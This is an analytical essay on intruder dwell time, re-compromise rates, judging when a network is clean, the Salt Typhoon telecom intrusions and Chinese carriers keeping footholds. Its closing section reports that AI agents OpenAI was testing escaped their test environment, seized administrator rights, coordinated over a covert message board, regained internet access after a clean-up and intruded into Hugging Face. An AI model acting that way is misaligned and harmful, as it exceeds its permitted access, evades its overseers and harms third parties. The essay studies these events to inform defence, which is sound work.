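In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had typically been inside for two weeks before anyone noticed, while spies had typically been inside for about four months. How often intruders return after an eviction is much less certain, because the few published rates mix failed clean-ups with new attacks and come from companies that sell monitoring.

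### What dwell time leaves out

Dwell time is the number of days "from first evidence of compromise to detection" (FireEye Mandiant, *M-Trends 2019*, 2019). Mandiant, which FireEye owned at the time and Google owns now, has reported the median for every year since 2011.

Dwell time stops at detection, so it does not show how long the eviction took or whether it worked. At the Office of Personnel Management, 68 days passed between the government's warning about the first intruder and the "Big Bang" that removed them, and dwell time would include none of those days. The second intruder's dwell time was 343 days, but that figure does not show that the agency had carried out an eviction on day 20 and missed them.

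The starting point is also uncertain. Investigators count from the oldest trace they can still find, so if an intruder arrived 300 days ago and the logs go back 90, the measured dwell time may be far too short. The definition also doesn't specify whether to count from the original break-in or from the first sign of the return when an intruder comes back through an old foothold, and the results could differ by years.

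### Why the median can fall while spies stay hidden

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median stay of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024 but down from 416 in 2011. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false or stolen identities.

A median is the middle value, so adding quick cases can lower it even if the slow ones don't change. Suppose a firm investigates nine intrusions with dwell times of 5, 10, 20, 60, 90, 120, 300, 400 and 500 days. The median is 90. The next year it investigates nine cases with the same dwell times, plus four ransomware attacks that lasted two days each, and the median drops to 20.

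According to FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020), the median dwell time in the Asia-Pacific region fell from 204 days to 54 in 2019, partly because 18% of cases were ransomware with a dwell time of zero. Without those cases, the median was 94 days. Yet 10% of the intrusions had lasted more than three years, and the longest had lasted 2,854 days.

However, ransomware explains little of the 2025 figure. It accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's investigations that year, and even among the other intrusions, victims detected 40.5% within a week. Better detection probably matters more. The median was nine days for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves and 25 days for those they learned of from an outsider, such as the police.

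A short dwell time doesn't always mean that the defenders detected the intruder, though. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker after a median of five days, usually through a ransom demand or the encryption itself.

The full distribution is more useful than the median:

| Dwell time | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
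| 8 to 30 days | 16.0% | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36.0% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Over 6 months, up to 1 year | 13.0% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Over 1 year, up to 5 years | 18.0% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 32% of Mandiant's cases in 2018 to just under 12% in 2025. Long intrusions may have become rarer, or Mandiant may have seen more short ones. The median stay rose in 2025, even though the share of these long intrusions fell slightly, because more intrusions lasted between a week and six months. Mandiant attributes the rise mostly to espionage and the IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of those it encountered, up from 8% in 2024.

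These figures cover only intrusions that have been found. Better detection can therefore raise the median as well as lower it, since a company that searches its network properly for the first time may discover an intruder who arrived three years ago. FireEye Mandiant suspected that this explained a steep rise in dwell time in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the EU's data-protection law had prompted organisations to look harder.

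### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

The longest stays in the 2026 edition involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network appliances, where ordinary security software can't run. Its dwell time averages 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the short edition for executives. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. A few very long cases can pull an average upwards, so the 393-day figure isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage.

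An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers BRICKSTORM on day 393 has no records of the first 303 days, about 77% of the intrusion, including the break-in. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, but one year of logs would still miss the first four weeks of an average case.

The intruders also avoided direct contact with the servers they stole from. From the appliance, they used valid passwords to reach the system that managed the organisation's virtual machines, computers that exist only as software on a larger machine. There they copied whole machines, including domain controllers and stores of passwords, and read the secrets out of the copies without switching them on. Security software on the originals therefore had nothing to detect. A responder who later examined the original domain controller might find no sign of alteration,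 even though the intruders had every password in it.

Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that footholds of this kind routinely survive standard clean-ups and reboots. He gives no rate, so "routinely" is a responder's impression.

### Footholds that somebody else left

Mandiant has one statistic that comes close to measuring missed footholds. Among intrusions whose entry route it could identify, 10% in 2025 came through a "prior compromise", a foothold that a separate group had set up. That was up from 8% in 2024. In ransomware cases, prior compromise was the most common route, at 30%, up from 15%.

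In every such case, another group used a foothold that defenders had not removed, but in most of them nobody had probably tried to evict anyone yet. Many ransomware groups get their access from specialists who infect large numbers of computers, for example through malicious advertisements, and then sell or hand over access to them.

Intruders now hand access to a second group much faster than they did a few years ago. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's earliest trace in the network and the second group's fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In many cases, the first group's malware automatically installs the second group's tool, and the second group uses it when it is ready.

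In one 2025 case, an employee's browser picked up a program called FAKEUPDATES from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, FAKEUPDATES installed a ransomware group's tool, and after another 45 minutes the group began exploring the network by hand. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) omits the 45-minute wait and gives 70 minutes as the time until the hands-on activity. Defenders had nearly two hours to stop the attack before that activity began, but after the first 70 minutes, deleting FAKEUPDATES alone would have left the group's tool in place.

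The category also excludes many missed footholds. An intruder who returns through their own backdoor doesn't count, because the foothold has to come from a separate group. One who returns with a password that nobody changed could appear under stolen credentials, which made up 9% of cases. Telling groups apart also takes judgement. Google tracks new activity under a temporary label until it has enough evidence to link it to a known group, so an intruder who comes back with new tools might look like a different group.

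The ransomware figure may also rest on very few cases. The shares Mandiant gives for the six entry routes (30%, 27%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 3%) fit a sample of exactly 30, though they also fit some larger samples. If the sample was 30, nine cases began with a prior compromise, which is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 48%.

### Published rates of return

Some organisations that hire FireEye Mandiant to respond to an intrusion also buy its monitoring service. In 2019 the company reported that 64% of these clients had later been the target of a significant attack by the same intruders or by others with similar motives. The rate a year earlier was 56%, over a period of 19 months. The next edition of the report used a different measure, under which the share of such clients attacked again within 12 months was 31% in both 2018 and 2019.

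The company had therefore published two rates for 2018, 64% and 31%, and their definitions explain most of the gap. The 64% figure covers clients that were targeted, whether or not the attack succeeded. The 31% figure covers events in which at least one system showed unauthorised activity that needed deeper investigation than an ordinary alert. The lower figure is closer to a rate of re-compromise, but it would still include a single laptop infected by an unrelated criminal.

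FireEye Mandiant took the 64% as evidence that organisations are much more likely to be targeted after a breach. That may be true, but the company gives no comparison rate for similar clients that had never had a breach. The regional figures also changed a lot in one year, from 91% to 78% in Asia-Pacific and from 44% to 63% in the Americas, which suggests that some of the groups were small.

Dell SecureWorks' *Tales from the Trenches* describes an organisation that had expelled intruders who were logging in through its virtual private network. It had closed their ways in, changed its credentials and set up two-factor login for all remote access. Two months later, monitoring software detected PlugX, a common backdoor, on one of the organisation's machines. The malware had arrived minutes earlier, probably in a file called "Resume" emailed to a member of the recruitment team. It tried to contact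 its control server but got no answer.

The responders then searched for machines that behaved the same way and found two more. Searching for the files and addresses from the first intrusion would have found nothing, because the intruders had changed them all. Dell SecureWorks suspected from the start that the earlier intruders had sent the email. If so, this was a new break-in by the same people, and the first eviction had worked. The company does not give its evidence for linking the two intrusions, and it was promoting the software that caught the malware.

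Lambert and Donohue's *Detection déjà vu* describes a less clear case from Red Canary. In the first incident, the company and its partner Kroll found a remote-control tool on a domain controller, malicious scripts in the registry and signs that the intruder had used a compromised web server to look for administrators. Kroll worked with the client to remove the footholds. When Red Canary and Kroll returned to the network months later, they found the same tool on another domain controller.

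This time the intruder was harder to spot, having set up new control servers, used files that appeared in no public malware collection, and hidden code inside the Windows service that tidies up disks. Lambert and Donohue believe it was probably the same intruder, who had learned from the first clean-up, but they do not establish how the intruder got back in. The new tools and servers don't settle the question, because the intruder could have installed them either with an old administrator password or after breaking in again.

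A return can begin before the clean-up ends. In one 2025 case, Mandiant was helping a ransomware victim regain access to its network when an employee downloaded another piece of booby-trapped software. It came from the same distributor as the first infection, who this time passed the access to a different criminal group. The security team, already on high alert, removed that group within two hours. This counts as a return if the distributor is considered the intruder, but not if the intruder is the group that did the damage.

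| Evidence | Sample | Follow-up | Old foothold or new break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye Mandiant, 64% targeted again | Clients who bought monitoring, number not given | Apparently 19 months | Not separated, and includes failed attacks |
| FireEye Mandiant, 31% attacked again | Clients who bought monitoring, number not given | 12 months | Not separated |
| Dell SecureWorks | One organisation | Two months to the return | Probably a new break-in |
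| Lambert and Donohue | One organisation | Some months to the return | Unknown |
| Mandiant, return during the clean-up | One organisation | None, as the clean-up was still under way | New break-in |

Case reports can't show how often intruders return, because companies write about notable returns and rarely about networks that stayed clean. Kaspersky's post-incident checks can't show it either, because the percentages are of findings rather than clean-ups. Surveys of ransomware victims can cover a wider range of companies and record repeat attacks, but respondents often won't know whether the second attack used something left over from the first unless somebody investigated both.

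### How to measure re-compromise

To measure soundly how often intruders return, investigators would list every network that a responder had cleaned, including the uneventful cases, and follow each from the day its defenders declared the eviction complete. They would search each one the same way at fixed intervals, rather than waiting for an alert. For each return, they would record whether the intruder had used an old foothold, broken in again or left too little evidence to tell.

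Follow-up after an eviction has to be long. The intruders who left FIRESTARTER on a federal firewall came back about six months after the agency installed the patches, so the case would have counted as a success in a 90-day follow-up.

Some clients will drop out during a long follow-up, for example because they change security companies. Leaving them out, or counting them as clean, gives the wrong return rate. Suppose a responder cleans 100 networks and intruders re-enter 10 of them by month six. Then 40 other clients cancel their contracts, leaving 50 networks to observe, and intruders re-enter 6 of those by month twelve.

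The raw rate is 16 out of 100, or 16%, which is too low because it counts the 40 lost networks as if nobody got back into them during the second half of the year. Dropping those 40 gives 16 out of 60, or about 27%, which is too high because it leaves out the six months that each of them stayed clean.

The correction treats the two halves of the year separately. In the first half, 90% of the networks stayed clean. In the second, 44 of the 50 still under observation did, which is 88%. The chance of staying clean for the whole year is therefore 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%, and the corrected rate of return is about 21%:

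1 − (90/100 × 44/50) = 0.208

Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method, and medical researchers use it when patients leave a trial early. It assumes that the networks that dropped out faced the same risk as those that stayed. The true rate may be lower than 21% if clients tend to leave because they feel safe, or higher if they leave because they are unhappy with the clean-up. It would be 16% if intruders got back into none of the 40 networks that dropped out and 56% if they got back into all of them, so a responder should publish the number of drop-outs along with the rate.

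The same example can show how many returns came from missed footholds. Suppose investigators trace 6 of the first 10 returns to an old foothold and can't explain 1. Of the 6 later returns, they trace 1 to an old foothold and can't explain another. Each later return counts as 1.8, because the 50 networks in the second half represent the 90 that were clean at month six. Intruders therefore returned through old footholds after 6 + 1.8, or about 8%, of all clean-ups, and the unexplained returns could add up to 3 percentage points. The remaining returns are new break-ins, which even a perfect eviction could not have prevented.

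Even this would undercount missed footholds, because it includes only those that an intruder used and somebody noticed. A network with a backdoor that nobody used for a year would be counted as clean.

Cyber-insurers may be in the best position to collect such data. A company that changes its security firm after an incident may well keep its insurer, which would hear about the next claim. But insurers mostly hear about attacks that cost money, such as ransomware, and a spy who returns to read email might never lead to a claim.

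## When can a network be declared clean?

Nobody can prove that a network is free of footholds, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one. Defenders can only claim that a search of stated scope and sensitivity found nothing. Scope means the machines, accounts and dates that the team examined. Sensitivity is the share of any existing footholds that its methods would find.

For example, a company with 2,000 computers might state that between March 3 and 14 its team examined 1,940 of them and every cloud account, had logs going back to December 1, and found no sign of intruders. Readers can see from this, but not from "our network is secure", that the team didn't examine 60 computers and knows little about what happened before December.

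A careful statement that a network is clean also lists the credentials the team replaced, because a search of the network cannot find passwords or keys that the intruder has copied elsewhere.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that after a clean-up there is a 30% chance that a foothold remains, and that a search finds 80% of such footholds. Out of 1,000 networks in this position, 300 have a foothold and 700 don't. The search finds 240 of the 300 and misses 60. It therefore gives a clean result for 760 networks, and 60 of those, or about 8%, still have a foothold:

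0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.079

If a second search also finds 80% of footholds, and its misses are unrelated to the first team's, it would find 48 of the 60 that the first team missed. That leaves 12 networks with a foothold out of 712 with two clean results, or about 2%. If the second team looks in the same places in the same way, it finds none of the 60, and the chance of a remaining foothold stays at 8%. Most second searches probably fall between these cases. One that finds half of what the first missed would leave a chance of about 4%.

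Two firms that use the same detection software on the same list of machines will tend to miss the same things, so hiring another firm does not by itself make a second search independent. If the first team examined files on disk, a second team that examines memory, firmware or network traffic is more likely to find something new.

The starting chance matters as much as the search:

| Chance of a foothold before the search | After one clean search | After a second, independent clean search | After a second clean search of the same places |
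|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 5.7% | 23.1% |

Nobody has measured the chance that a foothold remains before the scan, because published figures on how often intruders return mix missed footholds with new break-ins. It has to be judged from how thorough the clean-up was. A team that rebuilt every machine and replaced every credential might reasonably estimate 10%, while one that only followed the trail from a single alert might estimate nearer 60%. The same clean scan would leave the second team with ten times the risk of the first.

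Sensitivity is easier to estimate. A colleague can hide 20 harmless test footholds without telling the searchers where they are. If the searchers find 16, the estimate is 80%. With only 20 tests, the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, so a search that finds nothing could lower the chance that a foothold remains from 30% to somewhere between 2% and 16%. The 80% estimate is also probably too high, because the colleague can plant only the kinds of foothold she knows about.

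### Dormant footholds and missing logs

Searches find active footholds more easily than dormant ones, which weakens a second search even when a separate team does it. Suppose that 240 of the 300 footholds are active and 60 are dormant, and that a search finds 95% of the active ones but only 20% of the dormant ones. It still finds 80% overall, and a clean result still leaves an 8% chance that a foothold remains. But of the 60 footholds it misses, 12 are active and 48 are dormant, so a second search is likely to miss most of them too.

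A second team with the same strengths and weaknesses would find nearly all of the 12 but only about 10 of the 48. The chance that a foothold remains would fall to about 5%, not 2%. A third such search would lower it only to about 4%, because almost all the footholds left by then are dormant. The money would be better spent on a measure that works whether or not a foothold is active, such as rebuilding the most important machines.

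Missing logs make a search less sensitive. Suppose a team has no logs for the first nine months of an intrusion and so finds only 50% of the footholds instead of 80%. If the chance of a foothold was 30% before the search, it is still 18% after a clean result. A long stay also gives an intruder more time to create footholds, so the starting chance should be higher too. If it is 50%, the chance after a clean result is 33%.

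### Tests after reconnection

An intruder has to use a missed foothold to benefit from it, which gives defenders another chance to find it after the network is back online. This is why, after SolarWinds, CISA told agencies to keep watching their networks for weeks. How much defenders can conclude from a quiet period depends on the intruder's habits.

Of the 760 networks where one search found nothing, 60 still have a foothold. Suppose staff watch all 760 closely for 60 days. If the intruders work every day and staff would notice 80% of them, seeing nothing in that time lowers the chance of a foothold from 8% to about 2%, as much as a second independent search that found nothing. If a patient spy has only a 30% chance of using the foothold in that time, and staff have a 50% chance of noticing, the chance of a foothold falls only to about 7%. The intruders who left FIRESTARTER on a federal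 firewall waited about six months before they came back.

Decoys can make an intruder easier to notice. Staff create an account, file or password that no employee has any reason to use, and set an alarm on it. Ordinary monitoring produces many alerts that turn out to be caused by administrators doing their jobs, but a single login to a decoy account is strong evidence of an intruder. In 2023, an intruder at Cloudflare searched the company's wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". A fake key planted there might have exposed the intruder days earlier.

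An untouched decoy is weaker evidence that the intruder has gone. An intruder who only receives forwarded mail never comes across the decoy, and an intruder who already has a list of the organisation's accounts may be suspicious of a new one. Staff should therefore set up decoys while the intruder is cut off, and make them resemble the real accounts around them.

An independent assessment adds a second search by people with different interests. The team that did the clean-up has a reason to conclude that it worked, while a company that sells monitoring has a reason to find something. After its 2023 intrusion, Cloudflare asked CrowdStrike to investigate separately and published the conclusion. An outside firm's statement like this, called an attestation, is useful to others only if it describes what the firm examined and what it could not examine.

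A named official with the authority to keep the network offline, not the technical team, should then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An 8% chance of a foothold might be tolerable for a furniture shop but not for a system that carries out police wiretaps, and responders can't make that judgement for the organisation. Without such a decision, a manager can take a responder's "we found nothing" to mean that the intruders are gone, when nobody has accepted the risk that they are still there.

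The official should sign a record of the estimate, the systems nobody examined, and the events that would reopen the case, such as a login to a decoy or a warning from another victim. The record should have an expiry date, since an estimate based on what was known in March about the intruder's methods may be wrong by September.

### A server that went back online too soon

A network that passes a good search can still be unsafe to reconnect. Huntress' *Defence Impairment Olympics* describes a web server whose owner put it back online twice before finishing the repairs.

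On June 7, Huntress noticed the server running "whoami", a command that shows which account is in use. A website has little reason to run it. An intruder had uploaded a web shell hidden inside an image. Huntress's analysts removed it and gave the owner a list of repairs. The owner reconnected the server before finishing the repairs, and on June 10 the intruder uploaded another web shell. The analysts removed that one, the server went back online, and the intruder returned the next day.

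On the third visit, the intruder falsified the web shell's dates so that investigators could not tell when it was installed. They then ran a script that turned off the web server's logging, disabled antivirus and monitoring software, removed a filter that blocks malicious web requests, collected passwords and cleared the event logs. Huntress says it stopped the intruder before they could steal sensitive data or encrypt anything. But the cleanup had grown, because responders now had to treat any password stored or used on the server as stolen.

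The intruders were able to return because the owner had not closed the way in. Better searching would not have prevented this, since the analysts found the web shells promptly each time. Huntress could not identify the entry point with certainty because the server kept too few logs, although older records showed possible attacks on Adobe ColdFusion, a system for building websites. When the entry point is uncertain, the owner can't test whether a particular repair worked, so it is safer to fix every plausible entry point before reconnecting.

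### Salt Typhoon in the phone networks

One of the hardest public cases of declaring a network clean involves Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. China routinely denies such accusations. The group's campaign became public in 2024, and officials have counted nine US telecommunications companies among its victims, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen.

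Fortune (2024) reported that the group sought records of the dates, times and recipients of a large number of customers' calls and texts. It obtained call audio and the content of texts from a much smaller number, many of whom worked in government or politics. Its targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance. The group also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could have learned whom the US government was listening to.

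Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has pressed the carriers hardest about the clean-up. In *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A* (2025), she told a hearing that investigators had found weak passwords, equipment that carriers had not updated in years, and router flaws with patches that had been available for seven years. Allied governments have warned that Chinese state-backed groups alter routers to keep long-term access. Cisco found that Salt Typhoon had stayed in one victim's network for more than three years.

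A search for intruders may have to extend beyond an organisation's own network. T-Mobile's security team searched for months before it noticed unusual activity on an internal system, according to eSecurity Planet's *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The team traced the traffic to another carrier's router that was connected to T-Mobile's network. One night in November 2024, staff went to a data centre and cut the cable.

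Cutting the cable closed that route at once, without the need to repair the other company's router. But phone companies have to connect to one another, so a carrier can search every machine it owns, find nothing, and still be exposed through a connected carrier that has not finished its clean-up.

The US government had an early warning about these connections. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, a Reuters story of November 19, 2026, describes a June 2022 report that CISA commissioned. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks and warned that international connections between carriers could give attackers "trusted" access. CISA withheld it for four years, and it became public through a lawsuit.

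### Secure, contained or dormant

In early December 2024, US officials said it was impossible "to predict a time frame on when we'll have full eviction". Senator Cantwell attributes the remark to the US government in a July 2025 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), and she attributed it to the FBI at the hearing. By her account, AT&T and Verizon announced later in December 2024 that their networks were secure.

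AT&T's own wording was more careful. The Washington Times (2025) quotes it as "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time". The statement is rightly limited to what AT&T found, but it doesn't give the scope or sensitivity of the search. It also covers only activity, so it could still be true if a router contained a dormant backdoor.

The FBI's description over the following months fit AT&T's. *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) quotes Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, as saying in May that the intruders were "largely contained". He had received no signal that the victims had fully removed them from some networks. The carriers were still checking whether the group had set up other ways in besides the original hole, and were watching for it to resurface.

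Leatherman went further after he became head of the FBI's cyber division. In CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, he described the intruders as "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in", and said they were not actively infiltrating information. On this account, some of them had been contained but not evicted. He also said that the longer intruders have a foothold, the more ways they can create to hang on, and that an intruder who can spy on a phone network could later use the same access to disrupt it.

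A year after the first announcements, officials still disagreed about whether the intruders were gone. On December 12, 2025, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said intelligence agencies were giving him conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). "I believe they're still inside," he said. Some parts of the government thought the intruders were out, he said, but "they have not shown us".

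Some agencies may have been assessing whether the intruders were still active, and others whether they still had access. Warner said that some agencies reported no recent evidence of stolen data leaving the networks. That is good evidence that a group that steals data every week has gone, but weak evidence if the group may have stopped because it knows that investigators are looking for it. An agency could accept the same facts and still conclude that the intruders remained.

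Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, shows the danger of relying on visible activity. In early 2024, the FBI announced that it had removed the group's access to a large set of hijacked home and office routers that the group had used to disguise its attacks. In May 2025, Leatherman said the group was not nearly as active as before. But Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that Volt Typhoon had begun building a second relay network before the takedown and relied on it more heavily afterwards. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen publicly described this network in October 2026.

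The group typically took over a router for the second network, used it for one session, and then restored it to its original state. Anyone who inspected the router the next day would probably have found nothing wrong. In several cases, the group also erased or altered logs on the systems it attacked. Part of the drop Leatherman described could have been a move to equipment that was harder to watch, though he was speaking mainly about infected devices, and the FBI may have known more than he said publicly.

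### The withheld assessments

Independent assessments of AT&T and Verizon exist. In June 2025, Cantwell asked both chief executives for documents supporting their claims. Both companies confirmed they had hired Mandiant to assess the incident and check how far they had contained it, but they would not hand over the results. In July she asked Mandiant for its reports, a list of recommendations the carriers had not fully carried out, and records of the work's cost. Mandiant did not provide them either, apparently because the carriers had told it not to.

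The second item, a list of unfinished recommendations, may be the most informative because it would show Congress which parts of the networks were still exposed, even if the main conclusion was reassuring.

On February 3, 2026, Senator Cantwell asked the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, to call the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon to a hearing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. A spokesperson responded by pointing to the committee's December hearing on telecommunications threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*. AT&T and Mandiant declined to comment. There is no sign that the assessments have become public since.

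The carriers have an argument for secrecy, although they have not made it publicly. Such an assessment would probably describe weaknesses that the intruders could use, and it might also help customers sue. Cantwell's offer to receive any classified material through the Senate's security office partly addresses the security concern, but the carriers' concern about lawsuits does nothing to reassure their customers.

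Other evidence favours the carriers somewhat. Leatherman said he could not think of a victim that had wanted more contact with the FBI than it got. In February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, praised improved cooperation between the industry and the government, although CyberScoop (2026) reports that he still considered Salt Typhoon a broad threat. Debra Jordan, a former head of the public safety bureau at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, told the December hearing that some Chinese attacks might be impossible for any carrier to stop.

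Some victims may not have looked for the intruders. In June 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported that outside lawyers had told incident responders at two major US carriers not to search for signs of Salt Typhoon. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed person, who would not identify the companies. If it is true, those carriers' searches had a sensitivity of zero for this group, and a 30% chance that the group was still present would remain 30% after a clean result.

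Jordan argued for rules that would require carriers to plan their security and let someone verify that they had. The FCC had adopted similar measures in January 2025, including annual verification of carriers' security plans, but rescinded them in November. Its majority said that the earlier decisions relied on flawed legal analysis and proposed ineffective requirements. The majority may be right about the requirements, since an annual statement about plans would not reveal a backdoor on a router. But without them, the public can rely only on what carriers say and on the FBI's impressions.

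AT&T and Verizon could publish much more without helping an intruder. Mandiant could state how many routers it examined and how many there were in total, how far back the logs went, which kinds of system it left out, and whether the carriers had replaced the passwords and keys on their equipment. Replacing credentials matters outside the carriers too, because searching the phone companies' networks would not invalidate credentials stolen elsewhere. A June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo, quoted by Cantwell, reported that Salt Typhoon had "extensively compromised" a state's Army National Guard network and collected administrators' credentials and network diagrams that could help it break into the Guard's networks in other states.

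### Carriers that lost permission but kept their equipment

Regulators can make a similar mistake when they withdraw a company's permission to operate and assume that it has left. Between 2019 and 2022, the FCC cited national security in denying or revoking the authority of three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, to provide certain telecommunications services in the United States. In August 2026, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published its investigation of what happened next, which it summarises in *Stranger Pings* (2026).

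The FCC's orders did not require the companies to remove equipment, leave data centres or end private connections to other networks. According to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026), all three stayed:

- China Telecom's US subsidiary identified ten active sites in seven metropolitan areas where it had equipment and connections to other networks. About a quarter of its US transmission hardware came from Huawei, a Chinese maker that the FCC considers a security risk.
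- China Mobile's US subsidiary had 39 such entries in its records, across 27 facilities. One witness described the company as "basically a sales team", and its headquarters in Hong Kong approved the orders.
- China Unicom's US subsidiary had equipment and active connections in roughly ten data centres.

The companies were not intruders, and keeping the equipment was legal. The case resembles an eviction in that the FCC cancelled one kind of access and left the others in place, much as an organisation might disable an employee's account while her session on another website continues. The FCC's orders could control which services the companies sold under licence, but not their property, leases or private contracts.

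The committee loosely linked this presence to Salt Typhoon. In internet routing data from September 22 to 25, 2024, it found China Mobile's international network at least 192 times in routes to servers that CISA had tied to the hackers. The committee argues that such connections help keep attackers' servers reachable while defenders try to shut them down. It doesn't allege that the US subsidiary's staff knew about the campaign, and it acknowledges that the routing evidence doesn't definitively connect the company to it. Some overlap is not surprising, because a large network carries traffic to many servers.

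The committee also counted nearly 109,000 incidents since 2018 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong claimed US internet addresses without authorisation, which can divert traffic. It accepts that some may have been caused by mistakes or poor network management. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and going after Chinese companies.

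The committee found that China Telecom's US subsidiary kept no independent records of traffic flows, so its employees could not tell whether the parent company had changed the routes through equipment in the United States. Even an honest employee therefore had no basis for declaring these connections harmless.

The committee recommends giving agencies authority over the equipment that remains, paying for targeted removal, and requiring logs and monitoring until the equipment is removed. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security expert, agreed with many of its proposals but told Defense One that programmes to rip out and replace equipment were economically unrealistic and could disrupt carriers' operations. He compared the idea to "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one". Logging is much cheaper and could start sooner, but it would record only what the remaining equipment did after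 logging began.

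## What does eviction show about shutting down AI agents completely?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. Stopping one is a little like disabling one of an intruder's accounts, because anything the agent has set up elsewhere may keep working. An agent's operator has a large advantage over a company dealing with a human intruder, because the operator owns the computers the agent runs on. Even so, in early July 2026 OpenAI cleaned up after its own agents and resumed testing, and within days new agents broke into another company.

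### What a stopped agent can leave behind

Suppose a company uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices, and an employee stops it because it has been writing to customers who have already paid. The employee has ended one run of the agent, but several things may remain:

- a scheduled job that starts a new run every morning
- a second agent, which the first one launched to look up addresses
- a token for the company's accounting service
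- a file of saved instructions, including the faulty one, that every new run reads before it starts
- a copy of the customer list on an outside website

Most of these resemble footholds from ordinary intrusions. The scheduled job works like the one in Kaspersky's report that kept downloading a web shell again after it was deleted. The instruction file is more like an infected backup.

Some authors have connected the July incident with older security practice. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy are new, "not the moves it makes". It recommends familiar remedies such as limited privileges and short-lived credentials. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the fundamentals of security remain as vital as ever. The detailed comparison with the stages of an eviction is an inference from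 the published accounts.

### The clean-up of July 5 and 6

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got beyond their test environment. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents could fetch software packages from an Artifactory server on OpenAI's own network. Since May, agents in separate runs had also been using this server to leave notes for one another, which OpenAI had not intended.

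On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before and kept them for more than a week. On July 4 their heavy use crashed the server. The next day responders investigated the outage and found an account that the agents had created, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings.

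OpenAI staff then quickly took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on July 6 they brought a new server online. They also removed a login that all the agents had shared, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

This clean-up was good by the standards of earlier cases. The team preserved the evidence, rebuilt the server instead of cleaning it, and closed the hole before reconnecting, which the owner of the web server in Huntress's account twice failed to do. Yet an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board.

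Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new board. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of those agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

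### What the first clean-up missed

The events of July 8 look like a new break-in rather than a return through a foothold that the first clean-up missed. The agents' new route depended on a different, previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the new server had started empty, without the old messages. Some doubt remains because, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were also exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server on June 17, and the timeline does not include whether the July rebuild covered that server.

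The clean-up did not address the reason for the break-in. When OpenAI resumed ExploitGym, it launched tens of thousands of agents on the same kind of work. No model in OpenAI's tests had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, probably because some of them are impossible. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. An agent given an impossible task had nothing useful to do except look for a way around it.

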